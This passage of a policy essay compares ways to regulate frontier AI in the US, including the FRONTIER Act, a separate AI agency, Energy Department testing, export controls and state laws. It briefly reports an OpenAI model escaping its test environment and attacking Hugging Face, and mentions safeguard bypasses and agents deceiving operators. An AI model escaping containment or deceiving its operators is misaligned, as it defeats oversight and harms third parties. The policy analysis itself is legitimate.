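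The essay argues that using CAISI would be faster. It describes CAISI as under-resourced and weakened by the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, but expresses doubt that a new office would be better. A reasonable argument for a separate office is that developers may be more open with CAISI if its scientists don't also enforce the law, which was the problem with the June draft's confidentiality clause. If Congress passed both H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act, NIST would have a tester with a legal basis and authorised funding, and a separate office would regulate developers. However, the July bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to use CAISI's tests, and the separate office would still have no authorised funding.

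In a release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

That objection is slightly too strong. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary, notes that the Under Secretary would accept confidential incident reports from members of the public, which would include employees. However, the protection against employees losing their jobs for making such reports disappeared between June and July. An office with few staff of its own would depend heavily on these reports, so the lack of protection makes the staffing problem worse.

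The list of duties may also grow. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, sought to add language on containing AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing them. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September.

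### Trahan's November revision

Trahan's revision of 19 November addresses part of the criticism. It proposes an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. An assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, but this one would have a stronger position because the statute would establish the office itself and senators could question its head before the appointment. Confirmation would also weaken one argument that a developer might make in court, that an official with so much power needs the Senate's consent. But confirmations can take months, which would be awkward if the revision keeps the 180-day deadlines.

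The November revision would also let the office order corrections, which fills a gap in the July bill. Suppose Quarry has become very large, and its licensed verifier finds that a patient user can get past the chemistry filter. Under the July bill, the verifier would recommend a fix, and Quarry would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. If Quarry replied that it planned to do little, the Under Secretary could demand another assessment. But the bill has no express penalty for rejecting the recommendation, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order only if a catastrophe was imminent. Under the revision, the office could order Quarry to repair the filter.

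Most regulators have a power like this, and they use it far more often than they shut anything down. But using it requires more skill from the staff, because an official who orders a repair has to know what a good filter looks like and defend that opinion against the engineers who built the model. With this new power, the office's budget and pay therefore matter more than they did in July.

Creating an office and requiring Senate confirmation do not by themselves provide either. Trahan published a summary and said the full bill text would follow, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. That text will determine whether the office gets the authorised funding, broad fees and higher salaries that CAISI would have had under the June draft.

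Because Democrats will control the House from January 2027, the July text is probably a worse guide to the next bill than Trahan's version. That version would still leave the emergency power in a cabinet department. Senate confirmation would limit whom the president could appoint to run the office, but the president could normally dismiss that person at any time.

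## The case for a separate AI agency

Even under Trahan's revision, one department would both promote American AI companies and decide whether to suspend their models. Supporters of a separate agency want to end that conflict by giving frontier models their own regulator. No bill to create such an agency has reached a vote in either chamber of Congress.

### Proposals since 2017

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) made an early and detailed case for a separate agency. Tutt, then a lawyer at the Justice Department, proposed classifying algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain, from Type 0, a fixed set of instructions, to Type 4, a system that can repeatedly improve itself. The agency would leave most algorithms alone, set standards and disclosure rules for others, and require its approval before the most dangerous ones could be sold.

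Tutt modeled the agency's powers on the FDA's but its structure on that of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010. The law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren had argued that bank regulators had the power to protect borrowers but little interest in doing so, while the FTC was interested but lacked the power. Tutt expected the same split in the regulation of algorithms. Congress did not take up the design, and part of it would now be unlawful, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that the president could dismiss the bureau's single director only for cause.

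In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that his first step would be to create an agency to license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw licences and enforce safety standards, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. TribLive's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also wanted a dedicated regulator, but IBM's Christina Montgomery did not. Marcus's version would require developers to make a "safety case" and prove that a program's benefits outweigh its harms, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. Altman later changed position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release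 would be disastrous.

Two days after the 2023 hearing, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill to create a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission. Bennet had first proposed the commission in 2022 to regulate large online platforms, and the new version added language on AI. The bill died in committee. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework for an "independent oversight body". The body would require developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence, and it could audit them. The framework remained an outline. When the two senators wrote a bill in 2025, they gave the job to the Energy Department (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

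Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar revived the idea of a new agency in September 2026 with a bill to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would ban "superintelligence" permanently and pause advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work on an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

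Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*) thought it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Its chances may improve in January, although Wilkins (2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*) was unsure whether moderate Democrats would support it. The centre-left think tank Third Way also wants mandatory vetting before release, but Sexton (2026, *Check Before Launch*) proposes that CAISI or private verifiers do it.

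The Sanders–Casar department would be separate from Commerce but not independent of the White House, because a cabinet secretary would run it. The FDA isn't an independent agency either, since it belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services. Calling for "an FDA for AI" therefore means calling for approval before sale, without specifying where the approving office should sit.

### Why put one body in charge?

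Supporters argue that when several agencies are each responsible for part of a problem, none is accountable for all of it. The Office of Sen. Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future*, published in July 2026, would divide the work among three agencies. The National Security Agency would test frontier models before release, the FTC would keep a register of AI agents, and NIST would develop tests for whether models can generate abusive images. If Quarry 5 then broke into a bank while acting as someone's agent, the NSA and the FTC could each blame the other, whereas Congress would know whom to question if a single agency were responsible.

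A specialised agency also learns from the whole industry. FDA reviewers see the failed applications of every drug company, while each company sees mainly its own. An AI agency could notice that three developers had made the same mistake when testing whether their models help people make chemical weapons. That knowledge is only useful if staff stay long enough to apply it. An agency that regulates only AI can offer them a career in the field, whereas a department with many other duties may move them when its priorities change.

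The argument about trade has a precedent in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until 1974, when Congress split those jobs and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Third Way's *Trump Is Gutting the NRC* argues that this separation protects the NRC's credibility as a safety regulator. A regulator's credibility would matter to AI developers too, because if the Commerce Secretary clears a model during a sales campaign abroad, foreign customers have reason to doubt that the approval was based on the tests.

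Finally, one agency could collect all reports of incidents and complaints. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the FDA. Ten hospitals may each dismiss one odd case, but someone who reads all ten reports can spot a pattern. Biometric Update reports that one expert, Ho, urged lawmakers to combine pre-release testing with incident reporting, because testing alone can't find every risk. The FRONTIER Act would already send incident reports to one Under Secretary, so this argument for a separate agency is stronger against sector regulators than against Commerce.

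### Approval before sale at the FDA

In 1937 a company sold an untested liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The next year, as Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gave the FDA the power to review drugs before they were sold. At first, a company could generally start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Since 1962, companies have had to prove that a drug works and wait for the FDA to approve it.

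A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for human trials. If the agency does not object within 30 days, the trials can start. Phase 1 usually involves fewer than 100 people and mainly tests safety and dosage. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 often on a few thousand. The company then submits its results, and FDA doctors, chemists and statisticians check them, often reanalysing the raw data. The agency aims to decide on a new drug within about a year, or eight months for a priority case. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can demand further studies or withdraw the drug.

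Much of this could work for AI. Quarry would have to prove that its model was safe enough, rather than the government proving it dangerous. The phases resemble a staged release, in which a few vetted companies get Quarry 5 before the public does. The agency could also withdraw approval, and Quarry could switch off an online model faster than pharmacies could pull a drug from their shelves. But if Quarry had published the model's weights, people who had downloaded them would still have copies.

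The FDA's review timetable would be too slow for AI models. If Quarry finishes a new model every four months, a one-year review of Quarry 5 would end just as Quarry 8 was ready. Sexton makes the same objection. An AI regulator would need something like the change plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices, so that small updates would not restart the review.

It is also much harder to say what a general-purpose model has to prove. The FDA asks whether a drug is safe and effective for a stated use, and a statistician can estimate how often it causes harm. Tutt suggested a similar test for self-driving cars: with 95% confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate were exactly 1.13, the chance of it driving 265 million miles without a fatal accident would be:

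e^(−1.13 × 2.65) ≈ 0.05

So a manufacturer could pass by driving about 265 million miles with no fatal accident. That is expensive, but it is clear what to count. Quarry 5 might have only one user in 100 million who is willing and able to make a nerve agent, and that person would search for the one wording that gets past the filter. Testers would learn little about that risk from ordinary use by millions of other people. They have to search for the wording themselves, and they cannot reliably estimate the chance that they missed it.

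The FDA is also a warning about giving one agency too much to do. *The Fall of FDA Review* (Aaron, 2023) says the FDA regulates a quarter of the US economy and describes it as in crisis after a series of scandals. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* raises another danger, "check-box certification", where a company completes the required forms and gains an official seal without becoming safer.

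### Licences and resident inspectors at the NRC

Under the traditional two-step process for nuclear licensing, a company needs one licence before it can build a reactor and another before it can run it. The company submits a safety analysis that describes the plant, the possible accidents and how the design would contain them. Engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission question the analysis, an outside committee of experts reviews it, and the public can request a hearing. The first operating licence lasts up to 40 years.

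The licence sets limits on daily operation. If a backup generator stays broken for longer than the licence allows, the operator must shut the reactor down. The NRC has traditionally stationed at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They have offices on site and can enter most areas without notice, read the operator's records and watch tests. To keep inspectors from becoming too close to the staff, the commission limits how long they stay at one plant, usually to seven years.

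For AI, the main attraction is that inspectors could see dangers inside a company before it releases a model. Suppose two inspectors work at Quarry, and its licence includes the promise about the chemistry filter. They could read the score of 46 on the day of the test and see that nobody had switched on the filter. The FRONTIER Act's yearly auditor might find the breach months after the release. Inspectors could also notice weak protection of the model's weights, which a test of the model would not reveal. Wilkins reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would give the new secretary complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. There are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear plants, so the agency would not need many inspectors.

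But nuclear inspectors enforce limits that engineers derived from physics. In the analysis of a major cooling accident, for example, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F, because hotter metal reacts rapidly with steam and becomes brittle. Quarry chose its own chemistry limit of 40, and an inspector could confirm that Quarry had exceeded it without knowing whether 40 was safe. A reactor also stays in one place and changes slowly, whereas Quarry's engineers may change a model several times a week and can move a training run to a data centre in another country.

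The NRC's recent history also weakens the claim that a separate agency is safe from political pressure. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* says that executive orders in 2025 gave the White House budget office oversight of the NRC's rulemaking and required shorter licensing timelines. ProPublica reports that career experts have since been forced out.

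### Overlap and definitions

A new agency would enter a field where other agencies already have powers. The AI Now Institute points out that Congress would have to define the new agency's boundaries and probably move some duties to it from existing agencies. Otherwise, a hospital that used Quarry 5 to find tumours could face two regulators with different demands. Tutt argued, however, that agencies often share a field successfully, and that an industry finds it harder to capture two regulators than one. That is a reasonable defence of some overlap, though companies would have to do duplicate paperwork.

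The definition of AI is a more serious problem. Tutt's agency would have had authority over algorithms in any product, which today would include most software that uses machine learning. The Sanders–Casar bill is narrower but still very broad. Its ban would cover systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, according to the sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Current models already match people at many tasks. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive humans, which existing chatbots have to some degree. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but the secretary would decide which systems count as "advanced". That flexibility would help the department keep up with the technology, but it would also let one official decide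 which companies need permission to operate.

### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. When the head of a leading AI company asked Congress to require licences in 2023, critics suspected the same motive. Licensing can keep competitors out whatever the motive, because a licence costs a small company proportionately more.

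Suppose that a licence costs $50 million a year in tests, staff and fees. That is 2.5% of revenue for Quarry, which has annual revenue of $2 billion, but 83% for a new rival with $60 million. Delay widens the gap, because a rival that spends $15 million a month would spend $180 million during a one-year review before selling anything, while Quarry kept selling its previous model. Nuclear start-ups have faced costs on this scale. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design application.

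Large companies could also influence the rules. They have the most experience testing frontier models, so regulators would ask for their advice, and the resulting standards might describe what these companies already do. A rule that requires developers to monitor users and be able to withdraw a model would be easy for Quarry to follow but impossible for a rival that publishes its weights. Such a rule might still be justified, but it would remove a source of competition.

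Drug regulation offers mixed evidence. Small companies discover many new drugs, and the FDA can waive the application fee for a small company's first product. But these companies often sell the drug, or the whole business, to a larger company before the last and most expensive trials.

Supporters can reduce the problem by limiting the agency to a few developers. Training a model at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. No small start-up could reach the threshold by accident, so a licence would mostly burden companies that can afford it. This cost will fall as chips improve, and the agency would need to raise the threshold to keep small companies exempt.

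Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, consider computing thresholds arbitrary, so they would instead limit licensing by type of danger, starting with serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. All frontier models would need a licence from "a designated government entity", which need not be a new agency, and the required audits would count as approved after a set time. This automatic approval resembles the FDA's rule before 1962. It prevents an overworked agency from blocking a release through delay, but a model could go on sale without the agency having read its audit.

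Giving the agency a narrow remit addresses much of the criticism, but it also removes part of the case for creating one. If the agency oversees only a handful of developers, a patient with a complaint about a medical chatbot would still have to go elsewhere, and nobody would be responsible for AI as a whole. An agency overseeing so few companies would also depend on them for information and probably for recruits, which makes capture more likely. The remaining argument for a separate agency is that it would have specialised staff and would not also promote exports.

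Congress could also give the agency a sunset date, after which its powers would end unless lawmakers renewed them. Congress would then have to check whether licences had reduced danger or only competition. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June draft sets a three-year limit. That seems too short for a new agency, and good engineers may not join an office that could soon close. A compromise would be to put the deadline on the agency's fees rather than its powers, as Congress does with the FDA. The FDA's power over drugs is permanent, but every five years Congress must renew the fees that fund much of its drug review. However, the FDA negotiates the terms of each renewal with drug companies, so even this limited deadline gives the industry regular influence over its regulator.

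## The case for the energy and security agencies

The government already employs the weapons and hacking specialists that a new AI agency would have to recruit. The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill from Sen. Manchin's office that never passed. Some of the laboratories design nuclear weapons and use classified supercomputers to maintain the stockpile. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's own.

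Supporters argue that a model could do the most harm by helping someone build a weapon or by attacking a power grid, so its testers should understand weapons and cyberattacks. Suppose a tester asks Quarry 5, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, how to shape the explosives in a nuclear bomb, and it gives a confident answer. A private testing company probably can't tell whether the answer is right. US law treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone works it out, so nobody may give the company a correct answer to check against. A weapons physicist with a security clearance can check the model's answer, but only in a secure facility, because the physicist's assessment is also secret.

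Security agencies also know who is trying to steal the models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that on 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help companies protect their data centres.

The same memorandum shows a weakness in the argument, because it also directs security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. If NSA testers found that Quarry 5 was very good at breaking into computers, they would have found both a danger and a useful tool. The security agencies therefore have a conflict of interest as customers, just as the Commerce Department has one because it promotes American companies.

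Keeping a test secret stops developers from training their models to pass it, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the test was any good. Clearances can also be shared without moving the regulator to an energy or security agency. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of its work in classified settings.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

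Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to test AI systems. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Staff would try to get past each system's safeguards as skilled attackers would, and estimate how likely the system is to escape human control, help an enemy build a weapon or threaten critical infrastructure.

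Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and weights, along with details of how they built it. The duty would start when a developer took steps to begin training, so it would cover unreleased models, which the FDA and the FTC rarely reach. It would also apply to anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use. A five-person start-up that downloaded a very large open model and retrained it for a commercial product could have the same duties as Quarry.

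A developer that refused could not legally release its system, sell it or publish its weights. The bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million for each day of the violation and no maximum. If Quarry withheld its weights and released Quarry 5 anyway, it would owe at least $30 million after 30 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a court could impose at most $1 million a day for each breach of a safety framework.

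However, the bill sets no pass mark, so Quarry would have to cooperate with the tests but could still release a model that did terribly on them. The Energy Department would send it a formal report on the risks but could not block the release. Hawley and Blumenthal left the question of blocking releases for later. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, and would then update the plan every year. The Secretary would also have to prepare options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

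*Review* (2025), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post on the bill, calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding, which seems the more serious problem because the Energy Department would have to build its programme in 90 days with its existing budget.

The bill also covers harms that weapons scientists at a nuclear laboratory have no special insight into. Its list of "adverse" incidents includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

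The senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists no action since. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

### Cantwell's plan for the national laboratories

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on that committee, also wants the national laboratories to lead the testing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* reports her saying that they and the government's experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security must take the lead. She spoke at a hearing about a week after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.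 A witness, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, agreed that the government should deploy all of these laboratories and experts, and said that no other field accepts paperwork as the answer to dangers this large.

On 7 October Cantwell published a framework of six principles that gives the laboratories a smaller role than her remarks at the hearing suggested. NIST would write the safety standards with help from other agencies, and developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets them, according to *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Government and private testers would then keep testing the model.

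In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that tests of whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise. But private testers, the aide said, might be better at finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Dividing the work this way is sensible, and it limits the case for the security agencies. The model that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from its test environment, so by the aide's reasoning a private tester might have been the right one to examine it.

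The framework is not a bill, and it doesn't specify who would punish a developer that ignored the standards. The aide told Roll Call that the details would emerge in negotiations and could include civil or criminal penalties. The framework would also require developers to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

Six days later Cantwell and a Republican, Mike Rounds, wrote to the White House. They asked it to ensure that CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories could all test advanced models independently, with qualified private testers adding to their work (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). They also asked that CAISI get enough money and technical staff. Under this plan, the laboratories would supply expertise without Congress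 having to make the Energy Department a regulator.

Cantwell has had no part in the AI bill that Senate Republican leader John Thune is writing. But Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027, and she may return as chair of the Commerce Committee, where any new version of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would probably go.

### The June order and its disclaimer

While these proposals waited, the administration used powers it already had. According to BGR, Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of up to 30 days. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security led the design.

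The NSA's director selects models for review only by their hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order therefore uses the NSA's knowledge, but not that of the weapons laboratories, to decide which models need review.

The Congressional Research Service identified other gaps. A developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the danger. The order also relies on existing budgets. And the government would create an attractive target for hackers by collecting sensitive details about the models.

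The order's disclaimer of licensing is narrow. According to the Federal Register, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but another clause preserves any authority agencies have under existing law. The Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Export controls on Anthropic

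On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports need a licence. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. This one required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use the company's Mythos or Fable models. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

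The government acted after reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Bypassing them could expose the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick's letter cited the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026).

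The legal basis was new. Export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach foreigners. A person who uses Fable over the internet receives its answers, but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote access to software is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill now in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think Commerce lacks that power today. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

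On 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. On 30 June, it dropped the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). The government could then argue that the lawsuit was moot, which may leave the legal question open for the next developer.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that no other department had formally reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments all review applications for ordinary export licences, but an is-informed letter doesn't require their review. Kessler said the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce therefore made the strongest use of a security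 power over AI in 2026, with no formal role for the weapons laboratories or the NSA. This shows that security law can work quickly, but it is poor evidence that security agencies would make better decisions.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Commerce eased the controls on Mythos. It had planned to open the model to everyone. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI gave access to only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI wrote that this sort of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks (*OpenAI Has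 New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). The government agreed to a broad launch on 8 July.

In early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems, the White House finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It remained so in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether a participating developer may also share its model with a foreign government. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models.

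### Is this licensing without a statute?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Adam Conner also wrote, for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the review is "voluntary" in name only. The Center says the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Congress never passed a law giving the president this control. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic lost its two best models, and the Center regards Anthropic's loss as an implicit threat that explains why OpenAI agreed.

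The Center worries mainly about favouritism. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. The Center has no evidence that this has happened, but it points to a long dispute between the administration and Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports speculation that the government singled it out in June. Sexton adds that political decisions could also let more dangerous models onto the market.

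The administration describes its actions differently. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler told the House committee that the letter to Anthropic "wasn't based on a phone call".

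A licensing system normally bans acting without permission and lets an official give that permission. Officials gave OpenAI permission to launch GPT-5.6, but no law barred the company from launching without it. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the June order, S&P Global reported. His answer is better evidence for the Center's view than the GPT-5.6 launch, because a senior official linked the voluntary scheme to a penalty, which goes some way towards a ban.

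The threat is limited, though, because export controls apply to foreigners. Anthropic had to shut out Americans only because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could keep selling to Americans while it fought the order in court. "Licensing" therefore fairly describes the pressure on companies, but the government's legal power to enforce it is doubtful.

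Both sides of the June dispute accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a model. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to create a temporary power with public disclosure, review by judges and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic said at the time that it supported a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be one version of this power.

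### The September accord and its task force

The administration's next step was another set of promises, an accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Trump has called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, did not sign.

Security officials have a large role in the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that oversees the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's spy agencies and earlier ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon; Scott Kupor; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025. Clayton's office has no power to regulate private companies, but the FTC has some, and it could perhaps treat a company's false claim to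 have kept its promises as deceptive.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting its 120-day clock. At the same meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but it did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", although Stan mentions no penalty for it.

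The accord contained four commitments and no dates. At a meeting on 3 December the companies accepted these, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
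| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board, which would check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

### What the auditor pledge leaves open

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This could mean an evaluation, a compliance audit or an adequacy assessment. The pledge also doesn't specify whether the auditor must examine every model or only one, or whether it must examine unreleased models that a company uses internally.

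The pledge also doesn't include a standard. The companies will write their own minimum standards for internal controls, which are due a month after the auditors. The White House describes the controls as a way to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor who checked only this would examine the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but could ignore whether Quarry 5 helps a beginner make a toxic agent. Dangers of that second kind lead people to propose the weapons laboratories as testers.

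The listed commitments don't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the task force. They also set no date for finishing the audit, as Stan notes. If Quarry had signed the accord, it could have met the deadline by hiring an accounting firm on 30 December to review one old model against standards Quarry had not yet written, with a private report due in 2029.

The board meetings may also come too early, since a committee that meets in January to review compliance will probably have received little from an auditor hired in late December. The task force's 120 days run out less than two weeks after the January deadline, so it may have to recommend a policy on AI oversight before any of the new auditors has reported.

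## The case for leaving room to the states

Illinois law will require an audit from January 2028, whereas the audits promised in the White House accord are not a legal duty. Illinois, California and New York have all given existing state bodies authority over frontier developers. Some of the federal bills would take that authority away through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

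### Where three states put the job

None of the three states created a separate AI agency. California and Illinois chose the agencies that prepare for disasters. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has some relevant experience. Since 2017, it has required financial companies to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours.

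| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
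| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty for breaking a framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly compliance audit |

All three laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks these rules.

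New York's office has the widest powers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office write rules and consider further reporting duties, for example on what a developer learned after an incident. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but legislators would have to make any changes.

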